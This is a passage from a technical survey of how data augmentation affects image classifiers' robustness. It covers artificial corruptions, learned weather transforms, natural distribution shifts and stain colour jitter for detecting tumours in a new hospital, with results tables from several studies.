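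The distance measure correlated weakly with error on pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that their features represent brightness badly because it varies so much between ordinary photographs. For fog, the correlation over the 512 schemes was 0.68, but the measure did not predict the error of AutoAugment, a published scheme that an automated search had optimised for accuracy on clean images.

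This correlation may be confounded, because schemes with more transforms are more varied as well as more likely to come close to any given corruption, so variety itself might produce the gain. An experiment with AugMix, a scheme that chains simple transforms at random and overlays the results, separates the two better. Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 AugMix transforms, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained on small subsets. About 100 of the closest transforms were enough to beat full AugMix, though only by around one percentage point. Training on the most distant transforms did about five points worse. Similarity therefore matters even within one scheme, and similar transforms can help even when they are rare. This favours broad schemes, because adding transforms that resemble a new group of corruptions only slightly reduces robustness to the old ones.

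### Ten dissimilar corruptions

If similarity produces the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble neither the training transforms nor ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns found online, keeping the pictures recognisable to people. They sampled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each, and kept only those on which an ordinary model's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. Otherwise, a search for corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C would mostly have found the most destructive ones.

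For each new corruption in a candidate set, they measured the distance to the nearest corruption in ImageNet-C, this time between means. They then kept the ten corruptions that added most to the distance over repeated runs. The resulting test set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards, concentric sine waves, sparkles and the distortion of light passing through water. They used only a model with default augmentation for the selection and fixed the method before looking at the results of other augmentations, so they did not choose corruptions because particular schemes failed on them.

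The comparison covered AutoAugment, AugMix and five other schemes. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to square patches of the image. ANT adds noise from a distribution learned to be as harmful as possible. Stylized-ImageNet applies the style of other pictures to the training photographs, and DeepAugment distorts photographs by altering the internal values of an image-to-image network. The last scheme combines DeepAugment with AugMix. All the classifiers were ResNet-50s, and the table gives each gain as the difference from the baseline on the same test set.

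| Augmentation | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, old set | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (default augmentation) | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
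| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every scheme still beats the baseline on the new corruptions, but by less than on ImageNet-C. AutoAugment keeps the largest share of its gain, about two thirds, while Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth. The ranking also changes, although the two schemes with DeepAugment still rank highest. AugMix and Patch Gaussian differ by 0.1 points on ImageNet-C but by 4.2 points on the new corruptions. The exact gains of ANT and the two DeepAugment schemes over this baseline are less certain, because their results come from published models with different training settings.

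The remaining gain is also spread unevenly across corruptions, which the averages don't show. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error on single-frequency noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, and on blue noise from 68.6% to 34.9%. These two corruptions account for more than two thirds of its total gain. On the two sparkle corruptions, its error falls by 2.4 points on one and rises by half a point on the other. Blue noise may not belong in the set, because Mintun and colleagues concede that it resembles impulse noise and that their measure may be inaccurate for it. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, the baseline's error is 57.4%, compared with 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.3% for AutoAugment. AugMix would still lower the error by about three points.

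An augmentation can also do harm outside its range. On the corresponding set for CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian raised the error from 42.9% to 59.5% under chromatic aberration, a lens fault that separates the colours. Patch Gaussian's average error over all ten corruptions was still 3.3 points below the baseline's.

The new corruptions might simply be harder for any robust model, and matching the difficulty for the baseline alone cannot exclude this. Mintun and colleagues therefore tested five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation:

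| Model | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt with weakly supervised pretraining | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| ResNeSt-50d | 44.4% | 41.6% |

Three of them do better on the new set, one does about equally well, and one does slightly worse. The vision transformer, for example, has a higher error than DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-C (44.5% against 41.0%) but a lower one on the new corruptions (41.1% against 48.3%). These results support the explanation by similarity, although the models also differ from the ResNet-50s above in design and training.

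Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to training data and corruptions to test data. By this analogy, both datasets are tiny, with about ten basic transforms and 15 corruptions. Anyone who develops an augmentation while watching its ImageNet-C score can easily overfit to those 15 corruptions. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a second, dissimilar group of corruptions for the final test.

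### A rival explanation

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, attribute the gains to something other than resemblance to the test corruption. In their account, an augmentation helps if its outputs fill the immediate neighbourhood of the original image. A model with low loss throughout that neighbourhood also keeps a low loss when its weights change slightly, and earlier theory links this property, called a flat minimum, to better generalisation. Their bound is

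error on new data < error on augmented training data + ½ Div(D, T) + a complexity term,

where D is the original distribution, T is the new one, and ½ Div(D, T) is the total variation distance between them. Wider coverage of the neighbourhood reduces the complexity term. It leaves the divergence unchanged, because that term compares the new data with the original images and not with the augmented ones. If a corruption moves every image to a place where no original image lies, the divergence term is 1 and the bound is empty, as with the colour certificates.

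The theory also assumes that the augmentation can produce every image within some small radius of the original. A brightness transform with one parameter cannot do this, since it traces only a curve through a space of thousands of pixel values. Gaussian noise on every pixel can, but Patch Gaussian, the closest method to it in the table above, kept the smallest share of its gain. Flatness may still contribute to robustness, but similarity explains these results more easily.

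### Learned snow and rain

Robey and colleagues use the learned weather transforms described at the start to train classifiers in three ways. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) minimises the average loss. The other two methods approximate worst-case training. Model-based robust training (MRT) uses the worst of several random draws, and model-based adversarial training (MAT) uses the gradient of the loss to find more harmful parameters.

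In one experiment, Robey and colleagues tested these transforms on the same kinds of weather from which they were learned, but at higher severity. They used CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images graded by severity from 0 (clear) to 5. They learned each transform from unlabelled images at severities 0 and 2, trained a classifier with MRT on labelled clear images, and tested it at severities 3 to 5. They compared it with ERM on labelled images from severities 0 and 2. At severity 5, MRT raised accuracy from 60.9% to 70.7% for snow, from 47.5% to 70.1% for haze and from 66.9% to 74.8% for rain.

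MDA can also chain two learned transforms to prepare a model for two changes at once. On images of house numbers that became both brighter and higher in contrast, this raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.2%, although training included no real images with both changes. The chained transform imitates that combination, however, so the result shows how to model a combined shift.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, returned to these methods with the same traffic signs. Despite the title, they report no test of a snow-trained model on rain. They learned separate transforms for snow and rain at severity 2 or 5 and tested within the same kind of weather, so the only weather outside the trained transforms is at severities 3 to 5, for models trained at severity 2. In rain of severity 5 the results were:

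| Training | Accuracy in rain of severity 5 |
|---|---|
| MAT at severity 2 | 70.2% |
| MDA at severity 2 | 66.1% |
| MAT at severity 5 | 62.8% |
| MRT at severity 5 | 59.5% |
| MDA at severity 5 | 59.2% |
| Clean images only | 57.9% |
| AugMix | 29.7% |

The models trained on weaker rain did better in heavy rain than those trained on heavy rain. Snow gave the opposite result, and two of the methods scored two to three points higher at severity 5 when trained at that severity. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the best training severity depends on the corruption. Training on heavy rain may do worse because the learned transform hides some signs so thoroughly that the label no longer matches anything visible, though they do not test this.

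Searching for harmful parameters also seems to have mattered more outside the training range. MAT beat MDA by 4.1 points in the severity-2 comparison for rain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 7.2. For snow, with both methods trained and tested at severity 5, their accuracy did not differ significantly. This evidence is weak because it comes from five training runs per method, and the researchers picked the best versions to compare after seeing the results.

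AugMix did much worse in the rain than no augmentation. But Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ran it without its original consistency loss, on images of 32 by 32 pixels and with a network of only four layers. In an experiment by Robey and colleagues, AugMix got about 1% of photographs right under added snow, contrast or brightness. Random guessing among the 50 classes would get 2%, so a fault in the set-up is more likely than a real effect. Neither result is strong evidence of how AugMix performs at its best.

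### Tests since 2025

The error rates from 2021 are out of date because they describe ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet, but the dissimilar corruptions are still used. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, tested several augmentations on both the old corruptions and the dissimilar ones, taking the best of three runs for each. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, AugMix raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the old corruptions but only 3.0 on the dissimilar ones. Their own method, which combines generated images, style transfer and random simple transforms, raised it by 24.6 and 13.7 points respectively.

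Some augmentations instead gained more on the dissimilar corruptions than on the old ones. On CIFAR-10, Random Erasing, which blanks out part of each training image, gained 1.3 points on the old corruptions and 7.9 on the dissimilar ones. A combination of Mixup and CutMix, which blend two images or paste part of one into another, gained 3.1 and 9.8. The dissimilar set for CIFAR-10 includes checkerboards and lines that cover parts of the picture, so the larger gain for Random Erasing could come from its similarity to these corruptions. A scheme that looks weak on ImageNet-C may therefore be useful elsewhere, but scores on ImageNet-C-bar are also biased toward certain augmentations.

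Holding out corruptions is a weaker test when their similarity to the training corruptions isn't checked. *BIRD* (2025) starts with models trained on the main ImageNet-C corruptions, transfers their robustness to other models, and tests those models on four further corruptions, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. But training included several other kinds of noise and blur, and Mintun and colleagues had described the extra corruptions as perceptually similar to the main ones.

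*Control+Shift* (2024) measures how far images in shifted versions of CIFAR-10 are from their nearest neighbours in the training data, and finds that the drop in accuracy is roughly proportional to this distance. Augmentation makes the decline less steep but does not remove it.

ImageNet-C no longer tests robustness to unfamiliar corruptions for models trained on images from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures in a large web dataset, so they designed six distortions that should be very rare there, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other photographs or from bent vertical lines. The ranking of 40 models on these distortions had a Kendall correlation of 0.66 with their ranking on ImageNet-C, which means that about one pair of models in six changes order (ignoring ties).

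They also fine-tuned a large web-trained model on the distortions to check that the images still contained enough information. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics. Gains this large are possible when the training transform matches the shift. Since the fine-tuning included all six distortions, the experiment doesn't show whether training on five would have helped with the sixth.

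Models are not always robust to familiar corruptions either. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six foundation models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common image edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. The models were generally not robust. The edits changed their internal representations of images, and classifiers built on those representations lost accuracy. Further training improved robustness without making the models less useful, so large pretrained models can still benefit from training aimed at common corruptions.

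## Photographs from new sources

The corruption tests degrade existing photographs. A photograph from a new source differs because another person chose the subject, stood at another angle and used another camera. No simple formula reproduces all these differences, so for most image augmentations they are largely unmodelled shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. They asked whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones.

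### Effective robustness

Accuracy on the new photographs cannot answer this alone, because a model that is better in general usually does better there too. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted set beyond what its accuracy on the standard set predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set, and β(acc₁) is the shifted-set accuracy predicted from acc₁, using a line fitted to models trained without any robustness method. Taori and colleagues fit this line after converting each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

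To illustrate the measure with invented numbers, suppose ordinary models that score 70% on the standard set score 57% on new photographs. Suppose also that the relationship is a straight line in ordinary percentages, with each further point on the standard set corresponding to 1.1 more points on the new one.

| Model | Standard set | New photographs | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
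| Small network | 70% | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| Larger network | 80% | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Small network, augmentation A | 70% | 61% | 57% | 4 points |
| Small network, augmentation B | 60% | 50% | 46% | 4 points |

The larger network scores 11 points more than the small one on the new photographs, and its accuracy drops slightly less from the standard set to the new one (12 points instead of 13). But any ordinary model with 80% accuracy on the standard set would do the same, so its effective robustness is zero. Augmentation A adds 4 points beyond what standard accuracy predicts. Augmentation B has the same effective robustness but makes the network less accurate on both sets. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also compute relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data when a method is added to a given model. It is 4 points for A and −7 for B.

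### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They fitted the baseline to 78 standard models and compared it with models that had adversarial training, special augmentation or much more training data. Their natural test sets included ImageNetV2, which other researchers built by repeating the original ImageNet collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and from unusual viewpoints. They also included two sets of video frames and ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

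On ImageNetV2, standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly, and augmentation hardly changed this relationship. One ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression had an effective robustness of 13.3 points on ImageNet-C, which contains all four corruptions, but only 0.05 points on ImageNetV2. Another ResNet-50, trained on motion blur alone, reached 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, but its standard accuracy was only 67.5%, compared with 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so it resembles augmentation B.

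Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions correlated weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), ObjectNet (0.06) and ImageNet-A (0.02). The correlations were higher for single frames from the two video collections, at 0.6 and 0.5. The conclusion that synthetic robustness transfers little or not at all therefore fits some natural shifts much better than others.

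More training data improved robustness more often than any other method, but the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. A large network trained partly on 300 million Google images had 1.1, losing 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had −0.2. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet. Accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change, which suggests that more images of the same kind do not increase it. They suspect that the diversity or quality of the labels matters, but their experiments do not show whether it does.

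### Where augmentation helped

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion with other test sets. Augmentation improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and on photographs that were blurry when taken. It did not help when the country, year or camera changed (StreetView StoreFronts), or when clothes appeared at different sizes, at different angles or partly hidden (DeepFashion Remixed).

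The gain on ImageNet-R is larger than higher standard accuracy alone would explain. When Taori and colleagues added this test set to their comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points, and a larger network had 11.2. DeepAugment also gave some effective robustness on video frames, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two groups therefore disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest, and much of the difference comes from their choice of test sets.

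Some models trained on very large datasets did even better on ImageNet-R, with an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. But a billion images from Instagram may well include drawings and sculptures, so ImageNet-R may not be a new source for models trained on them. Taori and colleagues could not establish how many such renditions the data contained.

### Similarity as an explanation

The similarity that explained gains on artificial corruptions might also reconcile these results. On this account, augmentation helps with a natural change to the extent that its transforms produce something that looks like it. The results line up as follows:

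| New images | Main change | Did augmentation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Blurry photographs | Loss of sharpness | Yes |
| ImageNet-R | Texture and style | Yes |
| Video frames | Image quality, among other things | Sometimes |
| ImageNetV2 | Which photographs people selected | Hardly |
| ObjectNet | Pose, viewpoint and background | No |
| StreetView StoreFronts | Country, year or camera | No |
| DeepFashion Remixed | Size, viewpoint and hidden parts | No |

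Blur transforms resemble real blur, and DeepAugment's distortions give photographs odd textures and colours, somewhat as a painter might. None of the usual transforms shows the back of a chair when the training photograph shows the front, or replaces a French shopfront with one from another country. The correlations of Taori and colleagues point the same way. Effective robustness to synthetic Gaussian blur had a correlation of 0.67 with effective robustness on one set of video frames, which often have blur of their own, but −0.07 with that on ObjectNet. (A second version of the blur test, which used saved image files, gave 0.65 and 0.40, so the contrast is less secure than the first pair of numbers implies.)

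This is still an interpretation made after the results were known, so it is much weaker evidence than a prediction made before the test would be. Mintun and colleagues did not apply their distance measure to natural shifts, and a change of country does not correspond to a single transform whose distance could be measured.

One result does not fit this account well. An adversarially trained model with a special denoising design had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R, twice that of the best DeepAugment model, even though the faint noise used in adversarial training looks nothing like a sculpture. Its relative robustness was also 5.7 points, so this was not a case like augmentation B. Adversarial training may discourage a network from relying on fine texture, which paintings and sculptures don't share with photographs. If so, a transform can help by removing a misleading cue,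 even when its outputs do not resemble the new images.

In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers generated training and test images from different regions of a generative model's input space. The shifted images looked almost unchanged, but accuracy fell sharply. Even with RandAugment, which applies random simple transforms, a drop of around 10% remained. Visual similarity between training and test images therefore doesn't guarantee a small drop in accuracy. At best, a shift's similarity to the transforms predicts which drops augmentation will reduce.

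### Three kinds of shift

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models on six datasets. Four datasets showed simple objects, one contained wildlife-camera photographs, and one contained tissue slides. They built three kinds of shift from attributes such as colour. In a spurious correlation, an attribute is correlated with the label in training but not in the test, as when nearly all training squares are red. In low-data drift, some attribute values are rare in training, and in an unseen data shift they are absent.

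Three approaches often helped. The first was fixed augmentation, such as AugMix and RandAugment, which Wiles and colleagues call heuristic. The second was learned augmentation, in which a network called CycleGAN learns to change one attribute of an image, such as its colour, without changing the rest. The third was pretraining on ImageNet.

Learned augmentation did best against spurious correlations. For example, it can turn red squares blue, which breaks the link between colour and shape. Pretraining did best under low-data drift. When attribute values were absent from training, pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentation ranked highest most consistently. Learned augmentation gained less, probably because a network cannot learn to turn objects green from images that contain no green objects.

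AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment gave more variable results. Random colour changes were essential on two of the sets of simple objects, where colour was the attribute that shifted, but they reduced accuracy on the tissue slides. Wiles and colleagues suggest that transforms may waste the model's capacity when they do not match the way the images really vary. This agrees with the similarity account, but such a match is hard to check in advance. Colour changes looked sensible for the tissue slides, for example, because stain differs between hospitals.

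Pretraining had exceptions too, as it was not the best method under unseen data shift on either the wildlife photographs or the tissue slides. Wiles and colleagues also shrank the training set and found that heuristic augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation still did well. They see no way to choose the best method from the dataset alone.

### Tests since 2025

The closest recent repeat is *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* by Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), who compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets and trained over 100,000 models. They used the same three kinds of shift, but often combined two or three of them, as happens when a camera moves to a new forest where other species are common. Spurious correlation remained the hardest shift, and adding the others to it made almost no difference. A method that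 helped with one kind of shift usually helped with the others.

They also ran each trainable method with and without ImageNet pretraining. In the table, "constructed shifts" were made by selecting training images by their attributes. The real-world sets contain wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. The augmentation row averages four schemes.

| Average accuracy | Constructed, from scratch | Constructed, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
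|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-18 with augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |

On the constructed shifts, augmentation helped both pretrained networks and those trained from scratch. On the real-world sets, it raised scores by 6.7 points for pretrained networks but lowered them by 2.7 for networks trained from scratch. That loss may be noise, since it is not much larger than the stated uncertainty of 2.2 points on the ResNet-18 result, but there is no sign of a gain. Jeon and colleagues say that heuristic augmentation performs best overall on both synthetic and real-world data, but on the real-world sets this holds only with pretraining, and only as an average over groups of methods. A pretrained vision transformer without any of these augmentations scored 70.9%, slightly more than the best augmented ResNet-18, at 70.3%.

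The accuracy of large models used without further training varied much more. Seven of them, including versions of CLIP and GPT-4o, averaged 82.3% on the constructed shifts and 32.2% on the real-world sets. On the tissue slides, where random guessing scores about 50%, the larger CLIP model scored 50.0% and GPT-4o 58.1% with its best prompt. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures no longer describe the best available models, but they do show that broad pretraining does not guarantee accuracy on images from a specialised source.

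For everyday objects, newer pretraining has brought larger gains than were seen in 2020. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learns from images without labels. With a simple classifier trained on its fixed features, the model beat its predecessor by about 10 points on ImageNet-R and 13 on ObjectNet, where DeepAugment had given no effective robustness. It also had the best result on ImageNet-C. But these are gains in plain accuracy, and the comparison does not separate the effects of data, model size and augmentation.

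Robustness depends on the type of network as well as the data. *CNS-Bench* (2025) measures accuracy on generated images as a visual change grows stronger. Between no change and the strongest change, accuracy fell from 87% to 82% for a CLIP vision transformer and from 93% to 80% for a large ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet. It fell from 81% to 67% for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, as steep a decline as the ConvNeXt's, so CLIP's training method does not by itself make a model robust.

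Most users adapt a pretrained model to their own task, which can reduce its robustness. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) notes this risk and cites an earlier remedy, averaging the weights of CLIP from before and after fine-tuning. Augmentation during fine-tuning does not reliably prevent the loss. According to *D-GAP* (2025), generic augmentations often give disappointing results on new sources because they do not match the particular shift, and targeted ones require someone to analyse that shift first.

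Researchers have also started to build transforms that better imitate natural changes older schemes missed. *ForAug* (2025) recombines objects with different backgrounds and reports that this generally makes models more robust to several image shifts. The method helped most consistently when the existing augmentation was weak or moderate, though it could also improve strong pipelines. New backgrounds are one reason ObjectNet is difficult, so the similarity account would predict some gain there. Pose and viewpoint are harder to imitate, because a single photograph does not show the far side of the object.

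## Tumour detection in a new hospital

Camelyon17-WILDS tests how well tumour detectors work in a new hospital. It is one of the datasets in *WILDS* (2020), a collection for testing models on data from new sources. It contains about 456,000 small images, called patches, from 50 slides of breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, with ten slides from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. A model predicts whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of each 96 by 96 pixel patch contain any tumour.

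| Part of the data | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | First three | 30 | 302,436 |
| Validation, familiar hospitals | First three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation, new hospital | Fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test, new hospital | Fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

The fifth hospital became the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. Half the patches in every part of the dataset contain tumour, so random guessing scores 50%, and a drop in accuracy cannot be due to a different share of tumour patches.

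The baseline in *WILDS* is a DenseNet-121 image network trained from scratch with ERM. Over ten runs, it averaged 93.2% on new patches from the familiar hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. A rerun in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gave a similar pattern, with 96.6%, 78.7% and 67.3%. In the original experiment, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, although the runs differed only in their random starting points. Some runs did well everywhere, but there was no reliable way to identify them from the training and validation data.

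Much of the drop in accuracy at the fifth hospital occurs because the training set has no slides from that hospital, not because its slides are harder. When *WILDS* moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

### How dyes colour the image

Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so laboratories usually dye it with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most of the surrounding material pink. The exact colours depend on the dyes, the staining time and the thickness of the tissue, among other things. According to earlier work that *WILDS* cites, staining is the main source of variation between hospitals in this dataset.

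The Beer–Lambert law describes how dye darkens an image. Each additional unit of dye absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it, so the light that passes through falls exponentially with the amount of dye. If x is the fraction of light that passes through in one colour channel, then −log x, the optical density, is proportional to the amount of dye. With two dyes, the optical densities add up:

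−log x = s_H · m_H + s_E · m_E.

Here s_H and s_E are the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin at a pixel, and m_H and m_E measure how strongly each dye absorbs that colour. Red, green and blue each have their own equation, so anyone who knows the absorption values can calculate the amount of each dye from the pixel's colour.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, use this in a transform called stain colour jitter, which they take from earlier pathology research. With B as the severity budget, it works as follows:

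1. Convert the red, green and blue values of every pixel into optical densities.
2. Solve the equations for the amount of each dye. The method includes a third dye, the brown DAB, so that three equations have three unknowns.
3. Multiply each dye's amount by a random factor between 1 − B and 1 + B, and add a random offset between −B and B. All pixels in the patch get the same factors and offsets.
4. Convert the new amounts back into colours and clip any values outside the valid range.

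For example, suppose haematoxylin has absorption numbers of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.29 for red, green and blue, and eosin has 0.07, 0.99 and 0.11. A pixel with one unit of haematoxylin and half a unit of eosin is then purple, with the colour (0.50, 0.30, 0.71). With 10% more haematoxylin and 10% less eosin, it becomes (0.47, 0.30, 0.69). The change is small, and 0.1 was the largest budget Gao and colleagues tried.

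Adding an offset to a dye multiplies each colour channel by a constant across the whole image, because e^(−(s + c)m) = e^(−sm) · e^(−cm). Apart from the overall brightness, this is the colour shift for which Kumar and colleagues derived their certificate. The factor changes heavily stained pixels more than pale ones, which their colour shift cannot do. A laboratory that leaves its slides in the dye for longer may therefore produce a shift that stain jitter models but the colour certificate does not.

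### Useful and misleading differences

Gao and colleagues sort image features by whether they vary between hospitals and whether they help predict the label across all hospitals.

| | Predicts the label everywhere | Does not predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between hospitals | Useful: tumour features linked to cancer stage | Misleading: stain colour |
| Does not vary between hospitals | Signs of tumour that are equally common everywhere | Noise: which way up the patch is |

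Stain colour misleads a model because it happens to predict the label in the training data. Gao and colleagues plotted the colours of tumour and healthy patches from the three training hospitals and found that a simple colour threshold could help distinguish tumour from healthy tissue. With only three hospitals, such a correlation can easily arise by chance, and it may not hold at a fourth.

Three kinds of augmentation differ in what they randomise. Generic augmentation, such as flipping the image, changes only the noise. Targeted augmentation randomises the misleading features and leaves the useful ones unchanged. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between hospitals, including the useful features.

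### How the error falls with more hospitals

To compare these augmentations mathematically, Gao and colleagues use a linear model that predicts a number y. Each hospital has two hidden lists of numbers, μ_useful and μ_misleading, drawn at random from a normal distribution with variance τ². An image from that hospital shows both lists with added noise of variance σ². The correct answer is

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_useful · μ_useful + noise,

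where x_obj contains the predictive features that do not vary between hospitals, and the β terms are fixed weights. The misleading features do not appear in the formula. But a model trained on D hospitals meets only D pairs of lists, so it can learn to recognise a hospital by its misleading features and infer the useful ones from them. More images from the same hospitals do not break this link, because there are still only D pairs. At a new hospital the pairing is different and the inference fails.

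The results concern the excess risk, which is the expected squared error on new hospitals minus that of the best possible linear model. They assume unlimited images from each training hospital. Let p be the number of features that vary between hospitals, and let γ² = τ²/σ², which is large if hospitals differ much more from each other than images within a hospital do. Let

C = τ²γ²‖β_useful‖² / (1 + γ²).

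This is the reduction in squared error that the useful features make possible. Gao and colleagues prove the following:

- Without augmentation, or with generic augmentation, the excess risk is at least C(1 − D/p) as long as D is smaller than p.
- With targeted augmentation, it falls at least as fast as log(D)/D once D is large enough relative to the number of useful features.
- With domain-invariant augmentation, it is exactly C, however many hospitals there are, because the model can no longer use any feature that varies between them.

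Their simulations use 5 useful features, 500 misleading ones and γ² = 10. For these values the formulas give:

| Training hospitals | None or generic | Targeted | Domain-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | At least 0.99C | No bound | C |
| 120 | At least 0.76C | At most 0.43C | C |
| 300 | At least 0.41C | At most 0.02C | C |

The theorem for targeted augmentation does not cover Camelyon17, because the dataset has three training hospitals and the theorem requires at least 29, even with a single useful feature. Targeted augmentation also did better in simulations with fewer hospitals than the proof requires, so the theorem's conditions may be stricter than necessary.

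The theorems also do not show whether domain-invariant augmentation is worse than none, because they give only a lower bound on the risk of a model trained without augmentation. Domain-invariant augmentation has a risk of C, which is above that bound, but the risk without augmentation may be above it too. In simulations with only 5,000 examples in total, domain-invariant augmentation did better than no augmentation when there were few training hospitals, and worse once there were many. Generic augmentation also helped in those simulations, because it kept models from memorising individual examples.

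### Accuracy at the fifth hospital

Gao and colleagues tested these ideas on Camelyon17-WILDS with a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch, running each method 20 times. LISA blends images of the same class, including images from different hospitals. DANN and DeepCORAL train the network to represent images from different hospitals in similar ways, without adding altered images.

| Method | Familiar hospitals | Fifth hospital |
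|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| CutMix | 84.7% | 60.9% |
| MixUp | 86.9% | 69.4% |
| RandAugment | 94.9% | 75.3% |
| LISA | 91.0% | 73.6% |
| DANN | 86.1% | 64.5% |
| DeepCORAL | 92.3% | 62.3% |
| Stain colour jitter | 96.7% | 90.5% |

Stain jitter raised accuracy at the fifth hospital by 25.3 points, far more than any other method. It also did best at the familiar hospitals, so the added robustness caused no visible loss of accuracy there. CutMix lowered accuracy at the fifth hospital and at the familiar ones, perhaps because a patch assembled from two others mixes their cells.

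None of these methods randomises all the differences between hospitals, so the table does not directly test the warning about domain-invariant augmentation. The closest tests come from two other datasets. For photographs from wildlife cameras, Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto new backgrounds, either from any camera or only from cameras that had recorded the same species. The restricted version preserves information about habitat, which is useful because an elephant is unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest. Its macro F1 score, which gives rare and common species equal weight, was 36.5 on new cameras, against 34.7 for the unrestricted version and 30.2 without augmentation. For recordings of birdsong, the corresponding scores were 37.8, 33.7 and 27.8. Preserving the useful features therefore helped, but the unrestricted version already gave most of the gain.

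The gain from stain jitter was much smaller with a stronger base model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, and it scored 96.0% at the fifth hospital without stain jitter and 97.1% with it. These scores do not measure whether the model still encodes which hospital a patch came from.

### Cancer stage and the shape of cells

At two of the three training hospitals, most patients had stage pN1 cancer. At the third, nearly half had the later stage pN2. The stage reflects the size and number of tumours in the lymph nodes, and Gao and colleagues note that it also correlates with other visible features of the tumour. Cell shapes therefore differ between hospitals partly because their patients differ. A method that makes images from all hospitals indistinguishable has to suppress some of this variation, although cell shape is among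 the best evidence of cancer. Stain jitter changes only colour, so it preserves cell shape.

Recolouring slides preserves cell shape, so it does not prepare a model for a hospital where a different patient population makes other shapes common. Preparing the model for that requires slides from more patients, or a transform that can imitate tumour growth without making the label wrong.

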